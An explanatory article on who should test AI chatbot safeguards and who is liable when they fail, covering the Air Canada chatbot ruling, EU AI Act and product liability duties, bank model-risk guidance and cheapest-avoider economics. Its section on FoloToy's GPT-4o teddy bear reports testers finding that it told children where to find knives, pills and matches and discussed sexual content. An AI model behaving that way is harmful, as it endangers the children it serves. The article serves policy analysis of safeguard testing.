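The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made negligently, reasonable reliance on the statement, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares in the decision add up to $10 more than the total the tribunal used, so Moffatt probably got $10 too little.)

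Air Canada was well placed to prevent this mistake, because the refund rule was its own and an employee with the policy page open could have found the contradiction by asking the chatbot one question. The tribunal did not discuss who had built the chatbot or how much testing would have counted as reasonable care, but a deployer with good test records would at least have had some evidence of care to present. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a small sum of money, not an injury.

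### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, and systems that are covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as some medical devices. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current text, which divides the work roughly like this:

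| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| **Before use** | Carries out a conformity assessment, keeps technical documentation, runs a quality management system and signs a declaration | Assigns competent people to oversee the system; some deployers also assess its effect on fundamental rights |
| **During use** | Keeps the logs it controls | Follows the provider's instructions, monitors the system, checks that any input data it controls is suitable, and keeps logs for at least six months |
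| **When something goes wrong** | Corrects the system and informs others | Stops using a system that presents a risk, and informs the provider and the authorities |

A conformity assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and the provider can often do it without an outside body. Among Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. For products under Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law. If that law lets a manufacturer rely on recognised standards instead of an outside assessor, adding AI does not remove that option, as long as the standards also cover the Act's requirements.

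Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, contains no express duty to test safeguards. The European Commission's summary, *Article 26*, does not list one either. But deployers must follow the provider's instructions, so a provider could create such a duty by including a test in them. The fundamental rights assessment, which applies mainly to public bodies and companies providing public services, must describe the risks and the planned response but does not require anyone to try the system.

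*The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), lists site-specific technical validation among its key results but not in its table of duties for high-risk systems. The recommendation may come from the medical device rules and clinical guidelines the guide also draws on, but it is good advice for a hospital either way.

The pharmacy's bot may not be high-risk. Dennstädt and colleagues put chatbots that give general health information in the "limited risk" category, where the main duty is to tell people they are talking to an AI. A bot that adjusted doses for individual patients might count as a medical device, and the stricter duties could then apply.

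#### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer also takes on all of a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the pharmacy turned a general-purpose chatbot into a tool that decided how urgently patients needed treatment. Dennstädt and colleagues consider such tools likely to be high-risk. If so, the pharmacy would be responsible for the conformity assessment, even though it could not see inside the model.

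The July amendment requires the original provider to cooperate with a company in this position. This includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access "including for testing and validation" where relevant. Authorities can fine a provider that does not cooperate.

But the original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying, in as little as one sentence, that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a provider that never meant its chatbot for medical use, but a deployer that ignores this restriction takes on the full duty to assess the system without any right under this rule to the access it needs. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access the provider needs. The exemption does not extend to that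 paragraph, so it is unclear how much a supplier could still refuse.

The European Union has postponed all of these high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

#### A rule about missing safeguards

Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not put an AI system on the market if it is meant to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers a system built for other purposes if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system to produce such material.

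Here the law puts the duty on the party best able to test. Under the regulation's preamble, adequate measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent production of the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider could hardly demonstrate that without testing. Testing carries its own legal risks, because a successful attack produces illegal material. The preamble accepts red teaming to check compliance with the ban on child abuse material where national law provides a defence, but a retailer should not attempt it.

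### Product liability for software

The AI Act sets duties that authorities enforce, while product liability lets an injured person claim compensation. The product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected from 9 December in the original text.

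The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If its specific purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to do so, which could matter for a filter sold as a safeguard. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, so it would not cover Moffatt's overpriced tickets.

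Courts will still have to decide when a chatbot's bad advice is a software defect and when it is only wrong information. If the pharmacy's bot counts as a product, the pharmacy is probably its manufacturer, because the definition includes a company that has a product designed or puts its name on it. The provider would be the manufacturer of a component. The table shows what might then happen if the bot's answer injured someone.

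| Cause of the dangerous answer | Whom the customer could claim from | How the loss might end up divided |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's filter is defective at its default setting | The pharmacy or the provider | The pharmacy pays, then tries to recover the money from the provider |
| The pharmacy switched off a working filter | The pharmacy | The provider escapes liability if it proves that the pharmacy's design caused the defect |
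| The provider's update broke the filter, and the pharmacy had agreed to receive updates | The pharmacy or the provider | Neither can escape just because the fault appeared after launch, if it controlled the update |
| The pharmacy loaded an out-of-date leaflet | The pharmacy | The pharmacy has no claim against the provider for the leaflet |

In the first and third rows, the pharmacy may have to pay for a fault it had no realistic way to find. The directive allows a defence if no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. But that test is objective, so the pharmacy could not rely on its own lack of access if the provider's engineers could have found the fault. Some countries also exclude the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives Finland as an example.

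Contracts can affect who finally bears the loss, but they cannot limit what either company owes the injured person. A company that has paid can usually seek a contribution from others that are also liable. A manufacturer may waive this right against a small software supplier, so a pharmacy that buys a filter from a start-up should check whether the contract includes such a waiver.

If Air Canada had tested its chatbot thoroughly, it might have shown that it took reasonable care and so was not negligent. The pharmacy could not escape liability under the directive by testing, although it would probably have fewer injured customers to compensate.

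Test records could also become evidence. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant fails to do so. A company that never tested its bot has an advantage here, because it has no bad results to disclose. The directive partly offsets this by easing the burden of proof. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can then try to prove otherwise.

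How soon people can use these rules depends on where they live, because directives work through national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing their national laws. Austria's government had published a draft but had not submitted a bill to parliament by the time public consultation closed on 12 November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

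### What providers require of deployers

Providers also use their own documents to assign testing to deployers. ConductAtlas' *Developer Responsibility for Safety Testing* quotes the model card for Meta's Llama 4: "developers should perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications". This is sensible, since Meta can't test applications that don't exist yet. But the sentence sets no number of tests or pass mark, so a deployer could claim to have followed it after ten employees tried 20 prompts each.

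Meta lets developers download Llama 4, so a skilled deployer can look inside the model, but this access is of little use to most retailers. They would get more from the kind of help that the amended Article 25 describes, especially a list of known failures. If the pharmacy knew that a filter often missed misspelled messages, it could test those first.

#### FoloToy's teddy bear

Providers can enforce their rules by cutting off a deployer's access to their models. In late 2025 the PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy sold and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches in the house, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. It also discussed sexual practices in increasingly graphic detail.

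OpenAI suspended FoloToy in mid-November and told Gizmodo that its policies prohibit any use of its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and promised a company-wide safety audit, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. FoloToy's chief executive described the audit as internal.

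Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale* reported that the bear returned to sale about a week later, and that the company said its child protections were now stronger. A week is enough time to fix the conversations PIRG had published, but probably not to find out how the bear responds to the many other things children say over months of play.

Reports differ on which model the bear used after its return. Landymore wrote in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that OpenAI had apparently restored FoloToy's access, and Gizmodo found GPT-4o named on the company's website. But a news report carried by LexisNexis cited the same website as evidence that the bear now ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. If the bear did move to Coze, any tests on GPT-4o would be poor evidence of how well its new safeguards worked. A provider's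 suspension also protects children less if the deployer can switch to another provider within days.

OpenAI acted faster than a court or regulator could have, but only after an outside group published its findings. It cited a breach of its rules on minors, not a lack of testing. To prevent such failures, a provider's terms could require companies that make products for children to submit test results before launch, and again before the provider lifts a suspension.

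### How bank supervisors treat vendors' models

American bank supervisors have long expected banks to validate the models they buy, much as laboratories must verify the tests they buy. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out the current expectation. Three agencies issued it on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. It covers statistical models, such as those that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan.

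The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold a model's code, data or methods, but they still consider validating vendor products important to managing risk. The bank can validate the model itself or hire someone to do it. It should understand the model's design and the data used to develop it, compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes, and keep checking that the model suits its purpose. If the bank customises the model, it should document and evaluate the changes. Validation should generally come before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

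The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. Many deployers would struggle to give reviewers that influence. For example, a pharmacist who finds a dangerous reply two days before launch needs the authority to delay the launch.

These expectations are most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow them, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. A large bank therefore has detailed guidance on validating a vendor's credit model but not on validating a chatbot for its customers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the three agencies, announced plans to seek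 information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

The guidance still shows that a buyer can learn something useful about a model without seeing inside it. A bank can compare the number of borrowers who default with the vendor's prediction. The pharmacy could likewise measure common failures.

### The cheapest avoider of harm

A principle in the economics of law, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

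A case can be made for holding either the developer or the deployer of an AI system liable, for much the same reasons that support testing by each. The NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from a US government agency that advises on technology policy, gives good reasons to hold both accountable. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told the agency that regulators should focus on the companies that deploy algorithms, because those companies make the most important decisions about the algorithms' impact.

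An invented example shows why it matters who pays. Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same faulty filter. The provider could find and fix the fault for $50,000. Each deployer could find it and work around it for $2,000, or do nothing and expect to pay $300 in compensation.

If only deployers are liable, each will sensibly accept the $300 loss rather than test. The provider pays nothing either way, so it has little reason to fix the filter. The total harm is $300,000, six times the cost of preventing it. If the provider is liable, it saves money by fixing the filter.

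The pharmacy, however, should be liable for out-of-date leaflets. It might spend $500 checking that it has loaded the current ones, whereas the provider would have to study the documents of all 1,000 deployers. Making the provider liable would give the pharmacy less reason to do an easy check.

Critics of deployer liability argue that a company without access cannot prevent failures it has no way to detect. When the fault is hidden in the filter, making the pharmacy liable compensates the customer but does little to prevent the injury. A right to recover the money from the provider helps in principle, but a pharmacy that has paid out $300 won't sue to get it back.

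Supporters could reply that a liable deployer has other ways to reduce the risk. It can choose another provider, demand a warranty, launch a narrower bot or buy insurance, and an insurer may insist on better testing. If enough customers did this, the provider would have a reason to fix its filter even though nobody could sue it. This is plausible for a large bank, but a small pharmacy buying on standard terms can't negotiate much and can't easily tell which provider's filter is better.

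Lack of access also doesn't excuse the pharmacy for failures it could have found itself. It can see whether it has switched on the self-harm filter, and it can make a few phone calls to find out whether anyone answers handovers at night.

The NTIA's recommendation that developers and deployers share information suggests a fairer way to divide the loss. Suppose the provider knows that its filter often misses messages in Polish. If it tells the pharmacy, which then launches the bot for Polish-speaking customers without another safeguard, the pharmacy should bear most of the loss. If the provider doesn't disclose the problem, the provider should pay, even if more thorough testing by the pharmacy might have found it.
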